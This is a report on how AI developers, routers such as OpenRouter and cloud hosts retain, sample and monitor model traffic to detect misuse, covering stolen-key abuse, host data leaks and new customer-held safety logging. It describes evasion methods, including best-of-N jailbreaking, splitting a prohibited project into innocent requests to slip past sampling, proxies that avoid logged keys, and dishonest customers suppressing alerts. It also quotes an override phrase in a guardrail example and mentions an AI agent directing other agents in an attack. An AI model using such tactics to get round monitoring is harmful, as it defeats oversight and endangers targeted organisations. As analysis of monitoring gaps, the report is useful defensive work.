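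AWS noticed the exposed key the same day and emailed a warning, which Permiso deliberately ignored. On 1 August AWS noticed the key again and restricted the account, but the restrictions it used at the time did not cover Bedrock. On 5 August one user's requests rose sharply, into the thousands. AWS blocked the account's use of Bedrock about 35 hours later, about 42 days after the first misuse.

Over two days Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful requests. Almost all were sexual role play, apparently from users of a chat service running on the stolen access, and a small share involved child sexual abuse. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that the experiment cost Permiso $3,500.

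AWS objected that the researchers had ignored basic security practice and then chosen not to respond to its warning. That is a fair criticism of the 42-day figure, since many customers would have cancelled the key on the first day, but it does not explain why an account that AWS had already restricted could still use Bedrock. AWS added Bedrock to the restrictions for exposed keys shortly before Krebs published the story in October 2024, so the same test would probably have a different result now.

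AWS reacted first to the leaked key and later to suspicious activity on the account. Permiso's timeline doesn't show a classifier flagging the content of the prompts. A company can detect a good deal of theft from metadata alone. Permiso lists several warning signs, such as a long-lived key whose requests are labelled as coming from a web browser, or a key that makes calls normally made only by AWS's own website. AWS also offers customers GuardDuty, which looks for abnormal behaviour in their accounts, including unusual use of language models.

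Metadata might also help connect several victims. Nearly all the prompts that Permiso recorded came from one internet address in Moldova. If a cloud company saw that address using the keys of five unrelated customers, it would have a reason to examine those accounts together, even if none looked unusual on its own. None of the three companies describes such a comparison in its abuse-monitoring rules, though their security teams may well make it.

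Thieves try to avoid leaving evidence. The proxy software that Permiso most often came across, oai-reverse-proxy, also appears in Microsoft's complaint. By default, it checks whether an AWS key's owner records prompts and doesn't use the key if they do. The stolen accounts in regular use are therefore likely to be those whose owners can tell investigators the least about what happened.

Information about the customer can mislead investigators too. Before using some models on Bedrock, a customer had to submit a form with its organisation's name, its website and its reason for wanting access. Permiso found that thieves reused the victim's form if there was one and otherwise filled one in themselves. The cloud company might then have accurate information about the account holder but none about whoever was sending the requests.

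When a key has been stolen, an email from Microsoft or AWS about suspected abuse goes to the victim, who can cancel the key. That is probably the best outcome. Microsoft usually gives customers a chance to explain, but not when the abuse is severe or recurring, and a key resold to hundreds of strangers can easily produce both. If Microsoft suspends the account at once, the victim's own applications stop working, while the thieves can switch to another stolen key.

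## What routers see, screen and store

If the student sends all five exam questions through one OpenRouter account, OpenRouter receives all of them, whichever developers' models the student chooses. But it can connect the questions only if it has kept some record of each, and by default it keeps very little.

### What OpenRouter stores

OpenRouter stores metadata for every request, such as the number of tokens and the response time. It uses this metadata for its public model rankings and for the activity log that each customer can see. Customers cannot have the log deleted. OpenRouter tells those who ask that it needs the logs for operations and compliance and has no plans to offer deletion.

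OpenRouter stores the text of prompts and responses if the customer turns on either of two settings, both off by default. The first, private logging, saves the text so that the customer can find faults and compare models. An organisation's administrators can read everything its members send, and OpenRouter promises not to look at or use the text. The second lets OpenRouter use the text to improve its product in exchange for a 1% discount, which is unlikely to persuade customers who want to hide misuse.

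| Information | What OpenRouter does with it | Linked to the customer's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Stores it for every request | Yes |
| Text of prompts and responses | Passes it on without storing it, apart from the cases below | No stored text to link |
| Private logs | Stores them if the customer asks | Yes, but OpenRouter promises not to use them |
| Text shared for the discount | Stores and uses it if the customer agrees | OpenRouter does not promise anonymity |
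| Topic labels | Makes them for a small sample of prompts | No, unless the customer has agreed to share text |
| Suspected child sexual abuse material | May keep it for review and reporting | OpenRouter does not specify |
| Requests to "Safety Retention" hosts | OpenRouter or the host may keep them to prevent abuse | OpenRouter does not specify |

A host such as Google Cloud can know the account holder at least as well as OpenRouter does, because some customers use OpenRouter with a key from their own account at the host. The request still passes through OpenRouter, but the host receives it under the customer's account, so the host has both the text and the account holder's identity.

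OpenRouter may be unable to tell users apart when their requests come through another intermediary. In November 2026 OpenRouter's software began choosing hosts for requests made through Hugging Face, a site where people share models. According to Releasebot's *OpenRouter Release Notes*, Hugging Face's users keep using their existing Hugging Face credentials, so OpenRouter may know these requests only as Hugging Face's traffic unless Hugging Face passes on something that distinguishes one user from another. If a host returns an error, OpenRouter's software tries the next host within the same call, so two hosts may receive the same prompt.

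### A study of 100 trillion tokens

*State of AI*, the study of OpenRouter's traffic by researchers from OpenRouter and its investor a16z, is the best public evidence of how much a router can learn from metadata. Aubakirova and colleagues analysed records of billions of prompts and completions, totalling more than 100 trillion tokens and going back about two years. At the time, OpenRouter offered more than 300 models from over 60 companies (over 70 in the web version). Besides the fields described earlier, the records showed whether a customer had cancelled a request before the model finished.

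The study also used the records to follow users over time, grouping them by when they started and measuring how many in each group were still active months later. Although the data was anonymised, this required some stable way to tell users apart.

A router could use records of this kind to look for suspicious behaviour across models. They might show an account sending 40,000 requests to four developers' models in one night, or an account that abandons one developer's model and sends the same volume to another's the next morning. No single developer could assemble that history. Either pattern would be weak evidence of misuse, because a customer comparing models before choosing one could produce the first, and a price change could explain the second. The study did not test for misuse, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often such signals would be correct.

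OpenRouter produced the study's topic labels by running its classifier on a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses. The classifier's limit of 1,000 characters is around 170 words of English. In the translation firm's prompts, the application's instructions come before the user's letter. If the classifier started with those instructions and they filled the limit, it would give every letter the same label without reading any of them.

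The researchers grouped the labels into categories suited to studying what people use models for, such as programming, roleplay, translation and education. A request for malicious software would probably count as programming, and a request for a fraudulent letter might count as writing. For most analyses, the researchers also left out prompts that did not fit any main category, and these may include some unusual misuse.

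It is unclear whether customers had to agree to this sampling. The paper describes it as opt-in: customers who agree to share data for analytics pay less, and everyone else can keep their data out of the analysis. But OpenRouter now states in its documentation that it also samples prompts from customers who have not opted in. It stores the resulting labels but never connects them to an account or user ID.

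OpenRouter may have changed its practice after the paper came out in December 2025, or the paper may have described it wrongly. The paper also seems inconsistent, since it gives the sample as 0.25% of *all* prompts, which would be a strange way to describe a sample of volunteers. In the web version, Aubakirova and colleagues give the same percentage in the corresponding section but leave out the paragraph about opting in.

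### How little the sample would catch

Suppose a customer splits a prohibited project into 20 requests, each harmless on its own. An investigator would need at least two of them to notice any connection. If OpenRouter samples each request independently with a probability of 0.0025, the chances are:

- No request in the sample: 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95117
- Exactly one: 20 × 0.0025 × 0.9975¹⁹ ≈ 0.04768
- At least two: 1 − 0.95117 − 0.04768 ≈ 0.00115

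The sample would therefore include two or more of the requests in about one of every 870 such projects (0.12%). The customer would have to send about 670 related requests for the sample to have an even chance of including at least two. The chance that it would include all five of the student's exam questions is 0.0025⁵, or about one in 10 trillion.

Even if the sample includes two requests from the same project, nobody could connect them by their labels. Both might be labelled "programming", and OpenRouter has removed the link to the account for customers who have not opted in. Aubakirova and colleagues explain that OpenRouter used the classifier's results only as total counts.

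The sampling rate is adequate for market statistics. Out of a billion requests, 0.25% is 2.5 million, enough to estimate what share of use is programming. Sampling accounts would work better for finding patterns in one customer's requests. A router that chose 0.25% of its accounts at random and examined everything they sent would capture every request from about one in 400 misusing customers. But it would have to read and store all the text from those accounts, most of which would belong to innocent customers. OpenRouter does not do this with its sample.

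### Screening for child sexual abuse material

Screening for child sexual abuse material is the only content check that OpenRouter describes for all traffic, including ZDR requests. OpenRouter may keep flagged material for human review, and to report and preserve it where the law requires. Reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. OpenRouter says this exception does not allow it to keep other requests or to train models on what it keeps.

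The screening is new and may not have started yet. OpenRouter said in the June 2026 version of its *Zero Data Retention* documentation that it kept prompts only if customers opted in to logging, and it made no exception for abuse material. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that terms effective from 31 August added automated screening of uploaded files for child sexual abuse material and malware, though a model wrote that summary and no person checked it. OpenRouter's notice about screening all requests is dated 27 October and labelled a "planned update". On 20 November the documentation still used the future tense, "will screen", so 27 October could be the date of the announcement or the date screening was due to begin.

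OpenRouter's privacy documentation does not explain how the screening recognises abuse material. One common method is to compare images with a database of known abusive ones. Cloudflare's *Fight CSAM More Easily Than Ever* (2025) describes a tool that does this for websites. When a website's owner turns it on, Cloudflare computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each image that enters its cache. If the hash matches that of a known abusive image, Cloudflare blocks the image's address and emails the owner. This works well for copies of known images but cannot recognise a written request for new material. To catch such requests, a router also needs a text classifier.

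Checking requests as they pass through also means judging each one separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing checks compatible with zero data retention work this way, and warns that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. OpenRouter's screening could stop a single prohibited image, but it would let through most cyberattacks and frauds because it does not look for them.

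Customers can add their own checks, which OpenRouter calls guardrails. OpenRouter's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April customers could choose to block, flag or log requests that break a content policy. In May OpenRouter added a guardrail against prompt injection, which is text planted in a document or web page to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The guardrail searches for fixed word patterns, so it might catch "ignore your previous instructions" but miss the same instruction in different words.

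These guardrails can help an honest customer deal with misuse by its own users. For example, the translation firm could log attempts to make its application write threats. But a customer who is planning the misuse can leave the guardrails off.

### What "Safety Retention" adds

OpenRouter calls the middle of its three tiers "Safety Retention". This tier covers hosts that may keep requests only to prevent abuse. OpenRouter added it in the second half of 2026, and the June version of the ZDR documentation does not include it. OpenRouter does not give a general start date, but Google has required the tier since 18 October 2026 for Google models that customers reach through Google's Agent Platform.

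OpenRouter's definition of the category covers any request, whether or not a classifier has flagged it. Google may keep prompts for up to 90 days, but only if its safety classifiers flag them, as with many of its direct customers.

Because of this category, some hosts may now keep prompts from customers who have turned on ZDR. By default, OpenRouter lets ZDR requests from self-serve accounts (those that customers open themselves online) go to Safety Retention hosts, but excludes these hosts for enterprise accounts. Google might therefore keep some prompts from a small translation firm with ZDR turned on, but not from a large company with the same setting. Any customer can choose "ZDR only", but some models may then be unavailable.

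The Safety Retention category may be expanding to more models. In November, OpenRouter had Safety Retention hosts for Google's models and some others, including models with published weights on Google's platform. By early December, OpenRouter had added a separate setting for OpenAI to its API, which suggests that some hosts of OpenAI's models will also keep text for safety.

OpenRouter is inconsistent about who may store these requests. It says on one page that the provider, meaning the host, may retain them, and on another that "OpenRouter or the provider" may do so. If the second version is right, OpenRouter has allowed itself to build a record of what customers ask several companies' models, even when they have not opted in to logging. OpenRouter does not say that it keeps such a record, which would cover only hosts in this category.

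ZDR settings on a router can also determine whether a model's developer receives the text. In the June version, turning on ZDR for Anthropic's models removed Anthropic's service as a host but left Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform. For OpenAI's models, it removed OpenAI's service and left Microsoft's Azure. Customers could keep using the same model, but their requests would go to a cloud company's service, where developers do not normally receive prompts. OpenRouter has since reorganised these settings, so the choice of hosts may have changed.

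### Hosts that do not follow their policies

OpenRouter chooses hosts for zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests by their stated policies. If it cannot establish a host's policy, it assumes that the host both keeps prompts and trains on them. This cautious default doesn't help when a host has a clear policy and breaks it. In November 2026, an outside experiment showed that this was happening.

Researchers led by HD Moore at Dragos, a security company, sent almost two million test prompts to AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake AWS keys, called canary credentials, that led to an empty account. Each address and key went to only one provider in a single request, so if someone opened the address or tried the key, the researchers could tell which request had leaked.

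Researchers found signs that intruders had compromised at least three hosts, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The intruders took a couple of hundred keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Separately, several companies that resold access through a marketplace for AI models could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools.

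ZDR did not reliably prevent this. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, says that one Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the planted addresses for more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October, and for about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". This does not prove that anyone stored the prompts, because software might open links while answering a request. But Dragos also saw unique addresses being opened months after a single request, which is much harder to explain unless somebody had kept the text.

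On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each a host's entry point for a particular model. It included some of the 125 as a precaution, although they had not appeared in the researchers' findings. It also notified customers who might be affected and began adapting the test for regular use.

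*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter had still not named the three hosts by 1 December. OpenRouter linked to notices from Novita, Phala and Together, but these are not necessarily the three hosts it removed. It emphasised that the tests showed no breach of its own systems.

The experiment shows that OpenRouter had been classifying some hosts as ZDR without reliably knowing what they did with prompts. It does not show what share of OpenRouter's traffic leaked. Copies of prompts held by unknown parties do not help detect misuse, because neither OpenRouter nor an investigator can search them.

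Such copies can lead to more misuse. UA.News reports that the thieves used the test keys to try to activate models on Bedrock. If a programmer pastes real AWS keys into a prompt and the host leaks the prompt, a stranger can use models through the programmer's account, as happened with the account that Permiso set up.

### Other ways to build a router

Concentrate is another hosted router, meaning one that a company runs for its customers. Customers set ZDR separately for each API key, so a firm could turn it on for a key that handles medical letters and leave it off for one that handles advertisements. Concentrate lists 104 models available under ZDR through nine hosts, and warns that these hosts often do not include the model's developer. For example, customers who turn on ZDR get Meta's Llama models through Bedrock. On this router too, the ZDR setting can therefore keep text from reaching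 a model's developer.

A hosted router can also negotiate retention terms for its customers. An announcement on pbnews (2026) describes AI Gateway, a service that arranges zero data retention (ZDR) with hosts and enforces it, so that customers do not have to read each host's terms or remember the right setting for every request. One company therefore sets the retention rules for many hosts, and could equally require them to keep records for detecting misuse. The announcement presents ZDR only as a benefit to customers.

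A firm can run a self-hosted router, such as the open-source LiteLLM, on its own servers, without a separate company handling its requests in between. The firm's applications send requests to LiteLLM, which uses the firm's own keys to forward them to the developers and cloud platforms that host the models. Each host knows the firm as its customer, as it would without a router. Only the firm can see its requests across all the hosts, and it decides whether to log them.

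This arrangement suits a firm that wants to monitor its own staff or users. If one of the translation firm's users split a fraud across three models, the firm could find all the requests in its own logs, provided it had kept them and recorded which user sent each request. A hosted router would receive the same requests but could normally trace them only to the firm's account.

If a firm using a self-hosted router is itself responsible for the misuse, nobody else has a combined view of its traffic. OpenRouter could notice from its metadata that one account was sending heavy traffic to several developers' models. With LiteLLM, each host would see only its own part, while the firm would hold the complete log and have the most reason to delete it. Storm-2139's reverse proxies had the same effect, because the people selling the misuse also held the fullest record of it.

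## Retained logs and customer-held logs for detecting patterns across requests

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required prompts and completions to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. Until then, customers could use any Claude model on Amazon Bedrock without anyone storing the text. The new rule gave investigators a month of records to search, but many customers objected to another company holding their data. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were both offering an alternative in which customers store the text themselves and automated systems search it there.

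### Why Anthropic wanted a month of text

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a Covered Model has capabilities well beyond those of earlier Claude models, which would make misuse more dangerous. By 9 November, the list of Covered Models contained versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners.

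The rule affected businesses with ZDR, whether they bought Claude from Anthropic or used it through a cloud platform. It changed nothing for consumer accounts or for businesses whose text Anthropic already stored.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of what the company wants to catch. The attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each version independently has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A classifier that judges each prompt alone has to be right all 300 times, but 300 near-copies from one account are easy to spot in a stored log.

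A company could probably catch that attack without keeping the text, by storing a short fingerprint of each prompt and counting near-matches. The case for keeping text is stronger when the requests don't resemble one another. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. An IT administrator might ask all of these questions. An investigator would want to know whether they concern the same company and whether the person works there, and only the text is likely to reveal that.

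By default, no Anthropic staff can open the retained conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) gives two years as the limit for keeping flagged violations.

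### Bedrock at launch

On Bedrock, a customer sets a retention mode for an account or a project, and each model accepts only certain modes. At launch, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accepted only `provider_data_share`, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Customers who chose this mode agreed to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs, keep them for 30 days and have people review them. AWS warned in its launch post that the data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

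This removed the main reason to use Bedrock for customers who had chosen it because AWS kept developers from seeing their text. Chris Farris of Securosis, a security research firm, argued that AWS had been a neutral party between companies and model developers and now only passed data along. Anthropic would become a sub-processor, an additional company that handles a customer's data, so customers would have to amend contracts and reassess their legal grounds for processing. Farris also worried that the American government could demand the stored text from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, a law on access to data held by American companies.

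InfoQ quotes a German user who called the requirement a deal breaker. Another user had health data covered by a contract with AWS, but had no such contract with Anthropic.

Farris also criticised how AWS introduced the change. Anyone with a suitable key could switch on sharing for a whole account with a single call to Bedrock's interface. AWS gave security teams no warning. It also recorded the change in setting under a different event source from other Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms might miss it. AWS had a way to block the setting across an organisation, but Farris says it published the instructions only after the launch.

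AWS could have avoided most of those complaints by giving a few weeks' notice, though notice would not have helped a hospital that could not lawfully let Anthropic read its patients' data. Still, a customer's text could go to Anthropic only if someone with access to the customer's account had changed the setting. Older models were unaffected. For example, AWS doesn't store requests to Claude Opus 4.8, whatever mode the customer chooses.

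On 11 June TechRepublic reported that Microsoft, which offers Fable to customers through Foundry, had restricted its own employees' access to Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the 30-day rule. The restriction was not an outright ban, and the report does not quote a Microsoft statement explaining it.

The first version of the arrangement on Bedrock lasted three days. On 12 June AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US government export-control directive. Anthropic now lists Fable 5 as generally available on Bedrock again.

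### Conflicting accounts of where the text went

From the start, AWS and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of where customers' data went. In launch week, AWS told customers that their data would leave AWS's boundary, but Securosis found a support article in which Anthropic said that data retained from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if the text was stored on AWS's machines and Anthropic's software and reviewers read it there. Neither company had confirmed this in writing.

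By October, AWS had changed its account, saying that it stored and processed the retained text itself and did not share it with developers. AWS's current retention page lists `provider_data_share` as a "legacy" mode. The page covers Fable 5.2, so it dates from 9 November or later. Customers who still have the legacy mode on can leave it on, but it no longer leads to any sharing. Under the new mode, `aws_review`, AWS keeps Fable prompts and completions for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review them.

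AWS says it does not share content with developers "today", but it doesn't say there whether Anthropic received any text between 9 and 12 June. Someone who used Fable 5 on Bedrock in those three days therefore has AWS's original warning that the data would leave AWS, but no later statement about what happened to it.

AWS has also described its human review in two ways. In October, it said that it reviewed only Fable traffic that a classifier had flagged. On the later page, it says that it may review any Fable request and that Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. The later wording may describe the same practice more loosely, but customers have to assume that AWS employees can also read unflagged requests.

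The conflict remains on Google's platform. Anthropic states that retained data "stays in GCP" (Google Cloud), but Google Cloud requires customers to share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 logs with Anthropic. Anthropic may read the logs inside Google's cloud, as Farris suggested for AWS, or it may have been describing only the copy that Google keeps. The two companies' statements are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

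Google keeps its own copy of all prompts and responses through its "Advanced AI" logging. It stores the logs in the customer's chosen region, and its employees may read what its automated tools flag. Google does not encrypt these logs with customer-managed keys, which the customer controls and can withdraw. A bank that uses such keys for its other data on Google Cloud therefore cannot withdraw them to stop Google from reading these logs.

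| How the customer reaches Fable | Who keeps the 30-day record | Whether Anthropic receives the text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, bought directly or through AWS | Anthropic | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS said yes in June and no by October |
| Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google requires sharing; Anthropic says retained data stays in Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Yes, since Anthropic runs Fable there |

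The table covers customers who use the standard 30-day retention. On Foundry, a customer with ZDR has to set up a separate Azure subscription for Fable, because retention applies to a whole subscription.

The 30-day rule improved the logs for Anthropic's most capable models but left gaps for other models. On Bedrock, for example, AWS would keep the exam questions that the student sent to Fable but not those sent to Opus 4.8.

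### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. Automated systems compare related requests, but the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI's employees cannot read it. OpenAI presents the system as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) with its most capable models.

Suppose a bank has ZDR on OpenAI's API. It first sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. When an employee sends a prompt, OpenAI's model answers it and automated checks still examine the exchange. According to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, which summarises OpenAI's implementation guide, if a classifier refers the exchange for further checking or a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the bank's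 storage. The bank must not delete the record for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.

The bank can add its own key, so that OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record. Automated systems look for patterns across the stored exchanges. If they find one, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the bank's account. The bank can look up the exchange in its own records, and can send OpenAI the text if it wants to appeal.

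Under this system, ZDR therefore means that the bank keeps the text instead of OpenAI. As Convective points out, the bank now holds up to 30 days of sensitive exchanges that it might otherwise have deleted, and its own rules on access and deletion have to cover them.

Storing only referred and sampled exchanges keeps the record small, but an attack made of innocent-looking requests could slip through. No classifier would refer the student's exam questions. If the sampling rule selected one exchange in ten at random, the chance of storing at least two of the five questions would be:

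1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.08

The chance of storing all five would be one in 100,000. OpenAI may choose its samples more cleverly than this, and a classifier could refer exchanges that are only slightly suspicious. The questions in Houze's example would probably have a better chance of being stored than exam questions, because they at least concern computer security.

OpenAI can also impose two forms of retention on customers with ZDR, after telling them in writing. Private Retention with Private Safety Processing keeps encrypted logs on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and people may review them only if the law requires it. Safety Retention lets OpenAI's staff read text that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI can apply Safety Retention to particular customers when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

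It isn't clear who could open the logs in the first of these. In August OpenAI said that the customer would control the keys to text on OpenAI's storage, and that its personnel would have no copy of the keys and so could not read the text. Its later documentation allows for human review where the law requires it. Such a review would require either a key from the customer or a version of the service without customer-controlled keys. As a separate exception, OpenAI always keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

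OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Its documentation now refers customers to the paper's Appendix A for further information on Private Retention.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many companies accepted the security case for keeping 30 days of text but found it difficult to let Anthropic hold that text, especially in regulated industries. More than 100 customers helped with the design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Scott DePasquale, who heads a security group for large American banks. He said that eight of the group's members had worked on who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a human could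 look at the data.

A bank using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) provides storage in its own cloud account, encrypts it with its own keys, decides which employees have access, and logs who uses it. Anthropic or the cloud platform transfers the bank's prompts and responses there and promptly deletes the temporary copies. Metz reports that the customer must still keep 30 days of text, so EFS seems to store everything sent to Fable or Mythos. This makes it more suitable than Private Safety Processing for finding the exam questions, because all five would be in the bank's storage if they went to Fable.

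Automated systems then search a moving window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Metz describes "occasional 15-minute scans" but doesn't make clear whether a scan lasts 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. If each scan covers only 15 minutes of traffic, the system would need to keep some information between scans to recognise an attack spread over several days.

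Who runs the software depends on the platform. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that on Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. In Anthropic's announcement, a Wells Fargo representative says that the bank keeps its data while Anthropic operates the detection, which would fit a customer using Anthropic's own service.

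If the software finds something suspicious, it creates a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi), the case contains the category of harm, the case's status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The bank's security team can use the IDs to find the transcripts in its own storage. The team then reviews them and reports back to Anthropic.

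Metz, who interviewed the head of safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, reports that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the transcripts. In September Anthropic had written only that the alerts would go directly to customers, whose people would "take it from there". It is unclear what Anthropic receives when AWS or Google runs the software. An alert to Anthropic would have to leave an environment that Pogorelec describes as containing the whole flow of data, though the alert might contain no customer text.

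The customer decides what to do about its own employees and keys. Anthropic can enforce its usage policy as usual, and classifiers still check requests as they arrive.

### What customers could use by December

EFS entered public beta on 23 November, a date also reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). Eligible customers could use it through Anthropic's own service, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Pogorelec noted that support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come, although Anthropic had included Foundry and Azure storage in its September plans.

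In the meantime, Anthropic had given eligible customers temporary ZDR on the Fable models for their internal applications, so some customers were using Fable with no stored history. This left a gap in the policy, which Anthropic had justified by the need for such a history. Anthropic can withdraw the exception in response to misuse. On Bedrock, AWS set the temporary arrangement to end on 31 December 2026, after which it would store these customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days. AWS expected EFS to let them keep that text in their own storage under their own keys.

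OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI's documentation lists it as an option for customers with ZDR who meet extra technical requirements. OpenAI describes it as part of its own API, so it does not automatically cover customers who use GPT on Bedrock or Foundry. Neither OpenAI's system nor EFS affects ordinary consumer accounts.

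### Stolen credentials, a dishonest employee and a dishonest customer

Both systems give the customer most of the evidence, so their value depends on who is misusing the account.

In the first case, the translation firm is honest but a stranger has stolen its API key. Anthropic cited credential theft as one reason to monitor across requests, because it is hard to detect without looking for unusual behaviour. If the stranger uses the key to prepare cyberattacks, EFS should send the firm a Safety Case. The firm can read the transcripts, see that they have nothing to do with translation and cancel the key. It can recognise the theft much more easily than Anthropic, which may not know what the firm's normal requests look like. Under Private Safety Processing, the firm also gets the details, but OpenAI might suspend the account based on the signal before the firm has explained itself.

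This assumes that somebody at the firm reads the alert and that the thief has only the API key. An API key would not normally give access to the firm's cloud storage, but a thief with wider stolen credentials, such as an administrator's, might be able to read 30 days of prompts or delete the evidence.

A thief can also spread the work over API keys stolen from several firms, as Storm-2139 did. Anthropic and OpenAI both mention detecting misuse coordinated across accounts. One customer may have many accounts, and comparing those is fairly simple when all the text is in one place. But if five unrelated firms each hold a fifth of the evidence under their own encryption keys, some system would have to compare the text, or something derived from it, across all five. Neither company says in its announcement whether its software can do that. OpenAI might notice five alerts of the same type on the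 same afternoon, which would be a good reason to investigate but would not show that the alerts were linked.

In the second case, a bank employee uses Claude to look for ways into the bank's own payment system. EFS probably works best here, because the alert goes to the bank's security team, which can read the transcripts and use the bank's records to identify the sender. Anthropic would know only the account or workspace. Banks already monitor their staff, and many restrict who may see confidential material, so they would rather investigate themselves than have Anthropic do it.

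An employee who can change the storage settings could still defeat the system by deleting a transcript after an alert or marking the case as a false alarm. The bank can reduce this risk by putting different people in charge of the storage, the keys and the review of alerts, and its access log would help show who interfered. A three-person firm can do much less if one of the three is the culprit.

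In the third case, the customer itself is dishonest. A company might buy access to attack other businesses, with its owners and security staff all taking part. It would hold the transcripts and the keys, and it would receive the alerts. Abdullahi describes the customer as reviewing the flagged transcripts and reporting back, so the company could report that its employees had been testing their own defences. The alerts would also help it learn which requests attract attention.

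The developer would still know that there had been an alert and could act without the customer's agreement, but it would see only the alert's category and severity. Suppose a hypothetical service has 100,000 accounts, ten of which belong to attackers. If the software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one honest account in 200, there will be alerts for 9 attackers and about 500 honest customers. A reviewer who could read the transcripts might clear most of the honest customers in minutes. Without the transcripts, the developer has to suspend many innocent customers, wait for repeated alerts or believe what the customers tell it.

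Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alerts. Under EFS, that reviewer normally works for the customer. This arrangement is sensible when a single employee at a bank misuses the model, but it is nearly useless when the whole company is involved in the misuse.

The standard 30-day arrangement works better against the dishonest company because someone else holds the text. If the company uses Fable on Bedrock without EFS, AWS has its prompts and may read them, and the company cannot delete them. OpenAI could place a customer under Safety Retention and have its staff read flagged text, but it has to notify the customer in writing, which alerts an attacker, who can then stop or go elsewhere. OpenAI also cannot recover text it never stored, such as the requests that raised the suspicion.

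Eligibility rules offer some protection because both companies choose who may use these systems, and an established bank is more likely to qualify than a newly registered company. An attacker is therefore more likely to have an ordinary account, where OpenAI or the company responsible for Fable retention keeps the text. But approval is weak evidence of how a customer will behave later, and attackers can take over approved customers' accounts.

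### Whether either system reads another developer's traffic

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes examining requests to the other's models. OpenAI's system examines requests to its own API, and Anthropic's examines requests to Claude. Both systems support Amazon's storage, so a customer who uses both could have two collections of text in the same Amazon account, but each developer's software would need, and be permitted, to read only its own collection.

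If the student sends three questions to Fable and two to GPT through the developers' own services, EFS could find the three sent to Fable. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing stores only some exchanges, so it would have at most two of the questions, and perhaps none. Only the customer has access to both collections, so it would have to look for the connection itself, and it might need its own application's logs to see all five questions.

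AWS is in a somewhat better position on Bedrock because it operates EFS for Claude and keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models. But it applies each model's retention rules separately and does not describe comparing one developer's traffic with another's. If the customer uses EFS, AWS's staff are not supposed to read the Claude text.

### How well the systems work

Almost everything known about these systems comes from the companies that built them and the customers that helped. Abdullahi says Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS during private testing, but gives no results. The launch material for the two systems contains no detection rates or false-alarm rates. Praise from banks in Anthropic's announcement is good evidence that the storage arrangements suit them, but it does very little to show that the software can find an attack.

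The reasons for building the systems are better documented than their results. Pogorelec cites a September report by Anthropic on an operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. An attack like that leaves traces across many requests. Anthropic's report cannot show whether EFS would have recognised those traces, how soon, or how many honest customers it would also have flagged.

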